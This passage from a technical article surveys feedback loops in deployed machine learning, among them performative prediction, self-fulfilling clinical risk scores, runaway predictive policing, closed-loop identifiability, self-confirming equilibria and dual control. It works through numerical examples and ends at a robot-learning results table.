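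Liley and colleagues call this procedure naive updating. In their model, analysts compute a score from a patient's characteristics, doctors act on it, and the outcome follows. The analysts then fit the next score to the original characteristics and the final outcome, ignoring what the doctors did in between. For a given type of patient, each score depends only on the one before:

ρ(k+1) = h(ρ(k)),

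where h(ρ) is the risk that results when doctors act on a score of ρ. A higher score leads to more care and therefore less risk, so h slopes downwards.

Liley and colleagues assume that care changes smoothly with the score, that each score is estimated perfectly, and that every round has new patients from the same population. The function h then has exactly one fixed point, a score that correctly predicts the risk it produces. If the slope of h at that point is −1 or lower, the scores converge only if they start there, and otherwise they end up alternating between two values. The scores do converge if care responds only weakly to the score and risk only weakly to care. The hospital's 30% cut-off breaks the smoothness assumption, and no score there correctly predicts the risk it produces.

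For a smooth version, suppose doctors give care in proportion to the score, so that

h(ρ) = 0.4 (1 − 1.25ρ).

A score of 40% still halves the risk, while a score of 20% cuts it by a quarter. The slope is −0.5, and successive scores are 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and 27.5%, converging on 26.7%. A more effective response can make the updating less stable. If care were twice as effective at every score, the slope would be −1 and the score would alternate between 40% and 0% indefinitely.

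Naive updating can also hide improvements in the fitting method. Liley and colleagues construct a case in which the method improves each round and would give more accurate scores if nobody acted on them, but the accuracy observed in use does not improve. A hospital that relies on observed accuracy might then reject the better model.

### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo and colleagues answer this question for a much wider range of models. Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of cases that results when people act on that model. Retraining finds the parameters G(θ) with the lowest average loss on D(θ). The theorem has three conditions:

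- Sensitivity: changing the parameters by some distance shifts the distribution of cases by at most ε times that distance, measured by the Wasserstein distance.
- Smoothness: the gradient of the loss changes by at most β per unit of change in the parameters or in the data.
- Curvature: the loss curves upwards by at least γ in every direction, a property called strong convexity.

For any two models θ and θ′, retraining then gives

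‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖.

The ratio εβ/γ is an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is below one (ε < γ/β), retraining converges to a single stable model, which further retraining would leave unchanged. After t rounds, the distance to that model is at most (εβ/γ)^t times the original distance.

Curvature matters because it gives each dataset one best model, which moves only a little when the data move a little. Perdomo and colleagues show that without it, retraining may never settle. They use a loss of βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and an outcome y that always equals εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the lowest loss is at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next model has θ = 1. Retraining switches between these two values forever, however small ε is. They also construct examples where retraining fails to converge when the loss isn't smooth or the sensitivity is γ/β or more.

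*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that convergence is no longer guaranteed when a condition fails, but retraining may still converge. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, starting from 18,357 real credit records. The simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten characteristics, such as their number of open credit lines, to look safer. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. Only the weakest response tested, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition.

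Neural networks are generally not convex in their parameters, so the theorem doesn't cover them directly. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore redefines the framework so that the data depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data from earlier rounds.

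Pooling the data by averaging all rounds also steadies the hospital's score, which runs 40%, 30%, 33%, 30%, 32%, 30%, and settles at 30%. But the score alternates between the treatment cut-off and just above it, so doctors still treat patients only every other round, and the average complication rate stays at 30%.

### A stable model need not be a good one

A stable model is the best available for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. Each case has a feature X, equal to 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, so predicting a higher probability of heads makes heads more likely. Retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε), but the squared error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

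With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, the stable model predicts a 77% chance of heads when X = 1, and heads come up 77% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.179. The best model predicts 90%, which raises the true chance to 80%. It is overconfident, but its error is lower, at 0.170, because its prediction makes the coin more predictable.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the two models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. The models are therefore close together when the loss is strongly curved (large γ) and the data respond only weakly (small ε). But this result concerns prediction error rather than patients' health. In the smooth hospital example, the stable score of 26.7% is perfectly accurate, yet doctors who follow it reduce the risk by only a third, whereas a score of 40% would lead them to halve it. Liley and colleagues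 also show that even when naive updating converges, it does not necessarily minimise bad outcomes for a given amount of care.

### Wrong predictions that come true

In intensive care, a false prediction of death can come true if doctors respond with palliative care instead of treatment that would have saved the patient. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, using 31,269 records from a Boston hospital, where about 10% of the patients had died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the simulated doctor believed it, the simulation changed the recorded outcome from survival to death. The model then retrained on the altered records.

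In their main test, the first model had a false-positive rate of 20%, the share of surviving patients for whom it predicted death. If doctors always follow such a model, the share of deaths in the next batch of records rises from 10% to 28%. Over 50 updates, the false-positive rate on unaltered test records kept rising, even though the team chose a new decision threshold after every update to hold it at 20% on the available data.

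The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, did not reveal the problem. It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who does not. The AUC stayed level throughout because the model still ranked patients in nearly the same order while predicting death for more of them.

In another test, a model trained on the earliest records and never updated did worse than one retrained every year on clean records, but better than one retrained every year on altered records. Retraining on the newest batch alone raised the false-positive rate fastest, and including the original records slowed the rise. The effect was also much smaller when doctors were more sceptical.

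Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, studied design choices that affect how fast such errors grow. They again used the intensive-care records, along with datasets on income and credit risk, and assumed the worst case, in which every false positive is recorded as a positive outcome. The intensive-care model had a false-positive rate of 19% at the threshold that maximised F1, a standard accuracy score. A threshold with a false-positive rate of 9% gave a better AUC on average in later years. Larger networks deteriorated more when the initial false-positive rate was high, since they could fit the false labels more closely.

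How people correct errors also matters. A model with a 20% false-positive rate, with a random half of its errors corrected, performed better over time than an uncorrected model with a 10% rate, even though both produced about the same number of false labels at first. A stricter threshold lowers the false-positive rate by removing only errors near the decision boundary, while random corrections also catch some of the model's confident mistakes.

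Hospitals often test a model in a silent trial, which records predictions without showing them to clinicians. Adam and colleagues note that such a trial cannot reveal error amplification, because hidden predictions cannot affect patients' care.

### Accurate predictions and worse care

A model can do harm without being retrained, and may become more accurate as it does so. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital starts reserving the therapy for patients whom a model predicts will live longest. These patients have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit.

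Suppose half the patients have each type of tumour. Of the patients with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 25% without it. The new policy cuts average survival from 50% to 42.5%, yet the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.68 because the survival gap between the two groups has widened. In van Amsterdam and colleagues' own simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

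A change in AUC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how doctors treated patients before. The table gives van Amsterdam and colleagues' results for a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

| New policy | Earlier policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | harm | benefit |
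| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | benefit | harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat no one | benefit | harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Treat everyone | harm | benefit |

Calibration, the match between predicted and observed rates, is also an unreliable guide. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if it changed nobody's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. The first hospital score became inaccurate because it helped doctors prevent complications. It predicted that 40% of patients would have the complication, but only 20% did after doctors acted on the prediction.

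These results come from mathematics and simulation, without patient data, but the pattern of care they describe does exist. Doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer partly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

### Model output that enters the record as fact

A model's predictions can also enter its training data directly. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) considers a program that suggests tags for photographs. Some users accept the tags and post them online, where the developer later collects them as training data. The photographs don't change, but some of their labels now come from the model.

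Suppose two-thirds of the women in a set of healthcare pictures are nurses and the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A classifier that always gives the most likely answer will label every woman a nurse. If it labels 80% of each new batch and people label the rest, the share of nurses in the data rises from 67% towards 93%. A classifier that instead labels a random two-thirds as nurses keeps the share at 67%, although it gets more pictures wrong.

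Taori and Hashimoto measure bias with a statistic such as the share of women labelled as nurses. They call a training method consistently calibrated if this statistic differs by at most δ, on average, between a model's labels and its training data. If people label m new examples per round and the model labels k, the model's total bias never exceeds

δ (m + k)/m.

If the model supplies 80% of new labels and δ is one percentage point, the limit is five percentage points. This result is less severe than those for models that train only on their own output, because people keep adding labels at a steady rate. It also depends on the mix of inputs staying the same.

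They then simulated the loop on three tasks. In image classification, retraining on the growing dataset improved accuracy but increased bias, which stayed within the predicted range. In the task of labelling people's roles in pictures, gender bias grew substantially. In text generation, toxicity and repetition increased, but much less when the model sampled its text at random than when it used beam search. Training the beam-search model until it overfitted its data made it much more stable, because overfitted models tend to reproduce the proportions in their training data.

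### Patrols that find crime where they look

A predictive policing model affects which crimes are recorded, even if it has no effect on crime itself. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who patrols one of two areas each day. An urn contains a ball for each recorded crime, coloured by area. The officer draws a ball, patrols the area it indicates and returns the ball. If the officer discovers a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

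Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of days in area A and 11% of days in area B. A sensible allocation, in proportion to these rates, would send 48% of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues prove that if patrols are instead allocated in proportion to the crimes they have recorded, A's share falls to zero in the long run. Each visit to B adds slightly more recorded crime on average, which brings more visits and still more records. If the crime rates are equal, the allocation settles on a random split, with odds that depend on the starting records, so the model never learns that the areas are alike.

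Crimes that residents report reduce the effect because they enter the record no matter where the officer is. The paper's formula gives the following long-run shares when residents report crimes at the same 10% and 11% rates.

| Weight of reported crimes in the data | Share of patrols sent to area A |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 48% |

Even a modest independent source prevents most of the runaway effect in this example, though some distortion remains as long as discovered crimes count at all. The model doesn't account for biases that real reports may have.

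Ensign and colleagues also show that changing the prediction software's input data can remove the loop without changing the software itself. The basic idea is to correct for where the police looked. If one area was a quarter as likely to be patrolled as another, for example, each crime discovered there gets four times the weight. Every area must have some chance of a patrol, because no weighting can recover crimes from places that officers never visit.

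Police departments have used such software. Los Angeles, for example, was using PredPol when Ensign and colleagues wrote their paper. But the evidence for runaway feedback comes from simulations. Ensign and colleagues cite work by Lum and Isaac, who ran PredPol on historical drug-crime records from Oakland and an artificial population of drug users. In the simulation, PredPol repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the simulated crime rates.

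### Errors that vanish or spread

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, describe all such systems with one equation. Let f(t) be the probability density of the prediction residuals in round t. Collecting data, retraining and showing people the new predictions together turn it into the next density:

f(t+1) = D_t(f(t)).

One proof covers residuals that stay under a curve that becomes narrower and taller as a factor ψ(t) increases, but otherwise keeps its shape. If ψ(t) grows without limit, the residuals concentrate at zero. If ψ(t) shrinks to zero, they spread out without limit. Experiments on two synthetic datasets agreed with the theory.

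A model's residuals can shrink because people are following its predictions, even if the model has not improved. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 and a website values it at $340,000. If each sale price moves halfway from the last price to the website's figure, the house sells for $320,000, then $330,000, then $335,000. The website's error falls from $40,000 to $5,000, while each buyer overpays by more than the last. Statistical monitoring therefore needs evidence that the model's predictions have not influenced.

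### What happens in deployed systems

Measurements from working systems are scarce. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, which has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since October 2020. They reviewed 100 consecutive alerts and surveyed the clinicians who received them. The clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and those who agreed with an alert were more likely to act on it.

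The team used these observations to simulate retraining, without retraining the live model. The scenario closest to CHARTwatch's real use assumed that 10% of alerts prevented a bad outcome. Each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. This suggests that a hospital could retrain such a model once with little harm but damage it by retraining every year.

There is also some direct evidence from house prices. Adam and colleagues (2022) cite Malik's analysis of the Zestimate, the estimate that the property website Zillow publishes for each home. Malik found that the Zestimate amplified pricing errors, and in particular that overestimates pushed prices up. The analysis used past sales, so it is weaker evidence of causation than a randomised trial would be.

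### Correcting the record

The simplest correction is to record what people did in response to each prediction. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, a summary of another simulation study, stresses the need to track which patients a model's predictions have affected, because those predictions can also distort the data for other models. In the hospital example, a record of treatment would show that the 20% rate applies only to treated patients.

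Some developers go further and discard affected cases. Colacci and colleagues tested removing every patient who had an alert but no bad outcome, and found that this may help. This removes patients whom the alert saved, but also patients whose alerts were false alarms. The remaining patients with alerts all had bad outcomes, so the next model may overestimate the risk of similar patients.

Recording which patients were treated isn't enough to show what would have happened without treatment. Suppose half the hospital's patients are severe cases with an untreated risk of 60%, and half are mild cases with a risk of 20%, but the database doesn't record severity. If doctors treat only the severe cases and treatment halves their risk, 30% of treated patients have the complication, compared with 20% of untreated patients. Someone who compared only these two rates would wrongly conclude that the treatment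 does harm.

Analysts can instead model the outcome without treatment. If a trial has shown that treatment halves the risk, a rate of 20% among treated patients implies an untreated risk of 20%/0.5 = 40%, and doctors keep treating. But if analysts wrongly believe that treatment cuts the risk by only a fifth, they get 20%/0.8 = 25%, which is below the cut-off, and treatment stops. Liley and colleagues point out that such methods require analysts to know how doctors respond to the score, or to have several measurements of each patient per round. Older records can also help, but analysts can't easily tell whether they differ from new ones because the score changed care or because the disease changed.

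They also suggest keeping the old score in use and adding the new one on top. The new score then predicts the risk that remains after doctors have acted on the old one, which is when they will use it. In a simplified version, this gradually moves every patient towards the same level of risk, although the cost of care may be very high. In other versions, the scores fluctuate chaotically.

The most direct solution is to compute no score for a randomly chosen hold-out group. These patients' outcomes show what happens without the model's influence, and random selection makes the group comparable with everyone else. But their care may be worse because they lose any benefit of the score. In the hospital example they would go untreated, so a group of 100 would have about 20 more complications than if doctors had treated them.

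Leaving fewer patients untreated harms fewer people but makes the estimated complication rate less reliable. With 100 untreated patients, there is about a 2.5% chance that the observed rate will be 30% or lower, which would wrongly stop treatment in the next round. With 25, the expected harm falls to five extra complications, but the chance of this mistake rises to about 15%.

Whether the harm from a hold-out group is justified depends on the alternatives. If the hospital sees 1,000 such patients per round, naive updating causes an average of 100 extra complications per round, compared with 20 for a hold-out group of 100. Keeping the first score without retraining causes none, as long as the disease and its treatment stay the same. A hold-out group is therefore easiest to defend where conditions are changing or where nobody knows whether acting on the score helps. Liley and colleagues say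 the ethical consequences of a hold-out group need careful thought. Adam and colleagues warn that random variation in a model's recommendations could make clinicians stop trusting the model.

Hospitals can also randomise which clinicians see the model's predictions, and researchers can then compare patient outcomes between the two groups. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this design, a cluster randomised trial, as the best test of whether deployment is safe. It measures the effect on patients directly, and the clinicians without access provide records of care that the model did not influence.

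## Errors that the system's own behaviour hides

A record that includes every treatment still covers only the actions that somebody took. A simulator can match that record perfectly and still be badly wrong about actions that nobody took. If the system always acts the same way, it may never collect the data that would expose the error.

### Two coefficients and one controller

Suppose x is a machine's distance from a target. Left alone, the machine moves 20% further away at each step, and a controller can push it by an amount u. The next state is

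x′ = 1.2x + u.

The controller has always used u = −0.9x, so every recording shows x′ = 0.3x.

A developer now fits a simulator of the form x′ = ax + bu to these recordings. The true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1, but the simulator

x′ = 0.48x + 0.2u

fits them just as well, because 0.48 − 0.2 × 0.9 is also 0.3. Its prediction residuals are identical to those of the true model, so a monitor that watches residuals would find nothing wrong.

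This simulator causes trouble when a planner uses it to improve the controller. To find the push that brings x to zero in one step, the planner solves 0.48x + 0.2u = 0 and gets u = −2.4x. On the real machine, that push gives x′ = −1.2x, so each step overshoots the target and leaves the machine 20% further away on the other side. After ten steps, the machine is about six times as far from the target as when it started.

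More recordings of the same kind would not have helped, because every simulator with a − 0.9b = 0.3 fits them. The table shows what happens when the planner uses each of several such simulators.

| Simulator | Planner's choice | Real result |
|---|---|---|
| x′ = 2.1x + 2u | u = −1.05x | x′ = 0.15x |
| x′ = 1.2x + u (true) | u = −1.2x | x′ = 0 |
| x′ = 0.75x + 0.5u | u = −1.5x | x′ = −0.3x |
| x′ = 0.525x + 0.25u | u = −2.1x | x′ = −0.9x |
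| x′ = 0.48x + 0.2u | u = −2.4x | x′ = −1.2x |

Prior knowledge can rule out the dangerous simulators. If engineers know from the machine's design that a lies between 1 and 1.4, then b must lie between 0.78 and 1.22, and every remaining simulator leads to a controller that works.

Recordings made under the failed controller supply the missing information, because they require a − 2.4b = −1.2. Only a = 1.2 and b = 1 satisfy both this and the earlier equation. Pelckmans (2010), in *System Identification, Lecture 8*, proves for a model of the same form that the data determine both coefficients if and only if the controller has used two different settings. The system must therefore keep its old recordings, since the new ones alone would again fit many different simulators.

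### What the recordings must contain

Closed-loop identifiability means that data collected under feedback determine the model uniquely. Gevers, Bazanella and Mišković split this into two requirements in *Informative data*. First, different coefficients must give different predictors, which depends on the model's form. Second, the data must be informative, meaning that any two models in the family that predict the data equally well at every step are the same model. The machine's recordings are not informative in this sense.

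Persistent excitation is the usual test of whether the data vary enough. Put the simulator's inputs into a vector φ = (x, u). The excitation is persistent if the average of φφᵀ is a positive definite matrix, which means that the inputs vary in every direction. With u = −0.9x, this matrix is the average of x² times

[ 1  −0.9 ]
[ −0.9  0.81 ],

whose determinant is zero. The inputs never vary along the direction (0.9, 1), and the true coefficients differ from those of the wrong simulator by (0.72, 0.8), which lies exactly along it.

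*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes persistent excitation from finite excitation. Persistent excitation, as the paper defines it, requires enough variation in every time window of a certain length, while finite excitation requires it only in the stored data as a whole. Finite excitation is enough if the machine never changes, but if it does change, even varied recordings from before the change can't reveal its current coefficients.

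Random disturbances don't necessarily help, because the controller reacts to each one in the same proportion. Gevers and colleagues prove that disturbances alone make the data informative only if the controller is complex enough compared with the model. In the example, a controller that responded to the previous state as well as the current one would be complex enough. With a simpler controller, an outside signal must supply the missing information. A constant extra push would be enough in the example, provided the machine has no unknown constant force of its own.

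These results are for linear models with a few coefficients. A video simulator has millions of weights, and no realistic set of robot recordings will vary in every direction that affects its predictions.

### Calm operation and sudden bursts

Adaptive controllers, which re-estimate their model of a machine while running it, sometimes work well for a long time before the machine swings wildly and then settles again. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) links these bursts to a lack of persistent excitation. While the machine stays near its target, the data do not determine some combinations of the model's coefficients. Noise and small modelling errors can shift the estimates along those combinations without making the predictions visibly worse. Eventually the controller based on those estimates no longer stabilises the machine. The resulting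 swings provide enough information to correct the estimates, but the data lack that information once the machine settles, so the estimates can drift again.

The paper's remedy is to add input signals that contain many frequencies. Anderson (2005), in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, also makes the more general point that a model identified from data is valid only for a limited range of controllers. An adaptive system can therefore make itself unstable by adopting a controller outside that range, as the planner did with u = −2.4x.

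Åström's *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control* gives a small example. The real machine follows x′ = 1.5x + d + u, where d is a constant force, but the model x′ = cx + u omits that force. The controller's target is x = 1, and it updates c after every step. With d = 0.9, the system settles with x exactly on target and c at 2.4 instead of 1.5. The wrong coefficient compensates for the missing force, so the prediction is also correct. But a small disturbance now shrinks by only about 5% per step. With Åström's settings, the resting state becomes unstable once d exceeds about 0.95. The output then moves away from its target, although the machine's ordinary dynamics bring it back from large excursions.

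Noise can also cause bursts, because updating feeds sensor noise into the controller's coefficients. In Åström's simplest model of this effect, the average state always decays towards zero, but the variance becomes infinite if the coefficients are noisy enough. In that case, a long calm period is little help in predicting how large the next burst will be.

Caution can starve a system of data as well. A cautious controller pushes less when it is unsure what its pushes do. If a is known and the estimate of b has variance p, it uses

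u = −abx/(b² + p).

With a = 1.2 and an estimate of 1 for b, the push is −1.2x when p = 0, −0.6x when p = 1 and −0.12x when p = 9, which is too weak to stop the machine moving away. Small pushes also give little information about b, which raises the uncertainty and weakens the control further. *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (2025), a lecture from the Technical University of Denmark, calls this the turn-off phenomenon. It concludes that cautious controllers suit machines whose coefficients are nearly constant, but not those whose coefficients change. The uncertainty penalties that developers use against model exploitation probably carry a similar risk when the policy trained with them also collects the data for the next simulator.

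### Models that confirm themselves

In the first example, the simulator's error became apparent as soon as the planner used it. A self-confirming model is harder to get rid of, because planning with it leads to the same behaviour that produced its data.

Suppose that the cost of each step is x′² + 0.1u², which includes a penalty for pushing the machine. The best one-step controller is then about u = −1.09x. The simulator x′ = 0.57x + 0.3u fits all the recordings made with u = −0.9x, and the planner using it chooses u = −0.9x again. The costs below are for a step that starts at x = 1.

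| Controller | Cost in the simulator | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| u = −0.9x (in use) | 0.171 | 0.171 |
| u = −1.09x (best) | 0.178 | 0.131 |

The system's cost is 31% higher than it needs to be. The system forecasts this cost exactly, but its simulator predicts that the better controller would perform worse. Retraining doesn't reduce the error because no recorded data contradicts it.

Some self-confirming models are harmless. If the machine runs with u = −1.2x and the objective doesn't penalise effort, every simulator with a = 1.2b fits the recordings, and a planner that brings x to zero in one step chooses u = −1.2x with any of them.

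Economists developed the general idea for games, where it is called self-confirming equilibrium. Battigalli introduced it in 1987, and Fudenberg and Levine did so independently in 1993 (Formenti, 2026, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*). In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player responds optimally to their beliefs, and those beliefs agree with everything the player observes while acting that way. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen after other actions. Every Nash equilibrium, in which beliefs about the other players are correct, is also self-confirming, but a self-confirming equilibrium is often not a Nash equilibrium when players receive only partial feedback.

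### When no available model is right

In a self-confirming equilibrium in this sense, the system is wrong only about what it never tries. A system can also be permanently wrong about things it observes all the time if none of the models it can learn matches the world. Economists and statisticians call such a system misspecified.

Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define where such a system can settle. For a single decision-maker, a Berk-Nash equilibrium has two conditions:

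- The strategy σ is optimal given the decision-maker's beliefs.
- Those beliefs include only the models θ that best fit the data σ produces, meaning those that minimise

K(σ, θ) = Σ p(s) σ(x | s) E[ln(Q(y | s, x)/Q_θ(y | s, x))].

Here s is the situation, x is the action and y is the outcome. Q is the true probability of the outcome, and Q_θ is the probability the model gives it. The expected logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The formula weights each error by how often the situation and action occur, so errors about untried actions have no weight. If the true model is among those the decision-maker considers, the definition reduces to that of a self-confirming equilibrium.

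In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist assumes that sales equal a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true values are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside these ranges. In the only equilibrium, the monopolist charges 10 in one period out of 36 and settles on a = 40 and b = 10/3. That model predicts sales of 6.7 at the high price. The monopolist keeps selling about 2 at that price, but no model within the allowed ranges fits the whole record better.

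Esponda and Pouzo prove that, with finitely many actions and outcomes, at least one such equilibrium exists, and that if behavior settles, it settles at one of them. Behavior may never settle.

A wrong model doesn't always lead to wrong decisions. Suppose a worker believes that the marginal tax rate, the rate on extra income, is constant, when it rises with income. If the worker fits a straight line relating tax to income, with a free intercept, its slope matches the true average marginal rate at the chosen level of effort, so the worker chooses the right effort. If the worker instead treats the average tax rate, total tax divided by income, as the marginal rate, they work too much.

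Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, extend the definition to decisions that change the next state, which is the kind a system with a learned simulator makes. In their example, productivity tends to be high when an investor prefers to spend. The investor therefore invests mostly when productivity is low, and the resulting data, though accurate, make investment look less profitable than it is. Because the investor doesn't allow for this link, they conclude that investment pays badly and invest too little.

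Agents in a Berk-Nash equilibrium never suspect that all their models might be wrong. Formenti's master's thesis at ETH Zürich joins the two lines of work by giving partial feedback to agents who do suspect it. An agent values an action under a model q as

min over p of {E_p[reward] + c(p, q)},

where p can be any distribution of outcomes and c is a penalty that grows as p moves away from q. If c is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an action that q gives a 70% chance of earning 1 is worth only 0.58, so the agent prefers a certain 0.6. In Formenti's equilibrium, each agent's actions are best by a measure built from such values, and the feedback cannot rule out the models behind them.

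More informative feedback shrinks the set of these equilibria, which suggests that an extra camera can remove some hidden errors even if the robot's behavior stays the same. The effect of caution is less clear. In earlier theories, more self-confirming equilibria are possible when agents are more averse to uncertainty. Formenti finds that this can fail when agents also fear that all their models are wrong, though it holds again under two further assumptions, one of which is that agents can observe their own payoffs. The thesis studies games in large populations, so it applies to learned simulators only by analogy.

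### How much exploration helps

The obvious reply to all of this is that the system should explore. For a self-confirming model, the reply is largely right. If the controller in the two-coefficient example adds a small random push v, so that u = −0.9x + v, the recordings determine both coefficients. The standard error of b is then about

σ_e/(σ_v √N),

where σ_e is the size of the disturbances, σ_v the size of the random pushes and N the number of steps.

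If σ_e = 1, random pushes of size 1 reduce the standard error to 0.1 in 100 steps, but they double the average squared distance from the target. Pushes of size 0.1 raise that average by only 1% but need 10,000 steps to reach the same standard error. The total extra squared distance is about 110 in both cases, so a developer can spread it over more steps but can't avoid it. Large pushes may also be unsafe.

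Exploration doesn't remove the monopolist's error. The table shows what the best-fitting model predicts if the monopolist charges the high price more often than in equilibrium.

| Share of periods at price 10 | Predicted sales at price 2 (true: 34) | Predicted sales at price 10 (true: 2) | Real average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 36 (equilibrium) | 33.3 | 6.7 | 66.7 |
| 10% | 33 | 5 | 63.2 |
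| 50% | 32 | 4 | 44 |

More exploration improves the predictions for the high price, worsens those for the low price, and lowers revenue throughout. Only a wider range of models would remove the error.

Exploration can still make a misspecified model less harmful. Esponda and Pouzo describe an instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones by students whose results vary purely by chance. A bad result is usually followed by a better one and a good result by a worse one, so the instructor concludes that criticism works and praise backfires. An instructor who praised and criticised at random would correctly conclude that the two are equally effective. This instructor would still wrongly expect students who did well to keep doing well, but that mistake would no longer affect the choice between praise and criticism.

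Naveed and colleagues limit the cost and danger of exploration with a method called Dual-gatekeeper. Each time the system replans, it does the following:

1. It generates candidate manoeuvres that should be informative, each with a backup plan for continuing the mission without exploring.
2. It discards the pairs that fail a safety check covering the remaining uncertainty.
3. It discards those that would exceed a fixed budget for the extra cost of exploring.
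4. It carries out the remaining manoeuvre that should reduce uncertainty most, or continues with its previous safe plan if none remains.

The demonstrations use a quadrotor with unknown air drag and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. The guarantees require the true coefficients to lie in a range that the developers specify at the start, and the disturbances to stay below a known limit. They would not apply to a system like the monopolist's, whose range excludes the true values.

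### Dual control

Dual control formalises the trade-off between performing well now and learning to perform better later. Feldbaum introduced the term in 1960. According to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026), he observed that a controller must both direct the machine towards its goal and probe it to find out how it works.

Suppose the machine follows x′ = 1.2x + bu without noise, and b is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The average value of b is zero, so a controller that relies on the average sets u to zero. From x = 1, the squared distance from zero then grows to 1.44 and 2.07, and the controller gets no information about b. Setting u to 0.1 instead moves x to 1.3 or 1.1, which reveals b, so the controller can bring x to zero on the next step. Compared with leaving u at zero, this raises the expected squared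 distance by 0.01 after the first step and lowers it by 2.07 after the second.

To weigh such tests in general, dual control treats the system's uncertainty as part of the state. Let μ be the probability the system assigns to each possible model, and μ′ the same after it sees the next outcome. The lowest expected total cost from state x is

W(x, μ) = min over u of E[cost(x, u) + W(x′, μ′)].

An action that reveals a lot can lower the future cost, W(x′, μ′), enough to justify a higher immediate cost. The calculation determines the best amount of exploration, so the developer doesn't have to choose an exploration bonus.

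Sometimes that amount is zero. For linear machines with quadratic costs, Bar-Shalom and Tse proved that a controller can safely treat its best estimate of the state as exact if and only if its actions don't affect how uncertain that estimate is. An unknown b breaks this condition, because larger pushes reveal more about it.

The equation can rarely be solved in practice because μ ranges over every probability distribution on the possible models. *Local-Global Learning of Interpretable Control Policies* (2025) calls dual control generally intractable and describes the exploration methods used in reinforcement learning as somewhat ad hoc.

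*Minimax optimal dual control* (Rantzer, 2026) explicitly solves a worst-case version for machines with one input. The controller acts at random only while it has too little data, and then treats its estimate as exact. In a simulation of an unstable machine, it does nothing for the first three steps because exploring isn't yet worthwhile. It then randomises its push for one step, which is enough to learn quickly how the machine responds. The solution assumes the developer already knows how the machine behaves without control.

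## Robots that retrain their simulator as they learn

As a robot's policy improves, the robot does some exploring even without a plan to explore. The new policy takes the arm into situations missing from the old recordings, so the next recordings can reveal simulator errors that the earlier ones missed. But the policy may also exploit those errors faster than the new recordings correct them. Several groups ran such loops in 2026, with very different results. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes their work as a shift from training policies in a fixed simulator to improving the simulator at the same time.

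### What the simulator added in VLAW

In VLAW, the loop with the block-stacking and whiteboard-wiping arm, the policy learns to imitate both real and imagined successes. To measure what the imagined ones contribute, Guo and colleagues also trained a policy on real successes alone, with the same 50 real attempts per task in each round. Both policies started from 25 expert demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates over 50 tests per task.

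| Task | Start | Real successes only, two rounds | With simulator, one round | With simulator, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 62% | 88% | 80% | 92% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 46% | 76% | 72% | 86% |
| Opening a book | 56% | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| Scooping snacks | 44% | 74% | 72% | 92% |
| Drawing a circle | 22% | 56% | 68% | 78% |
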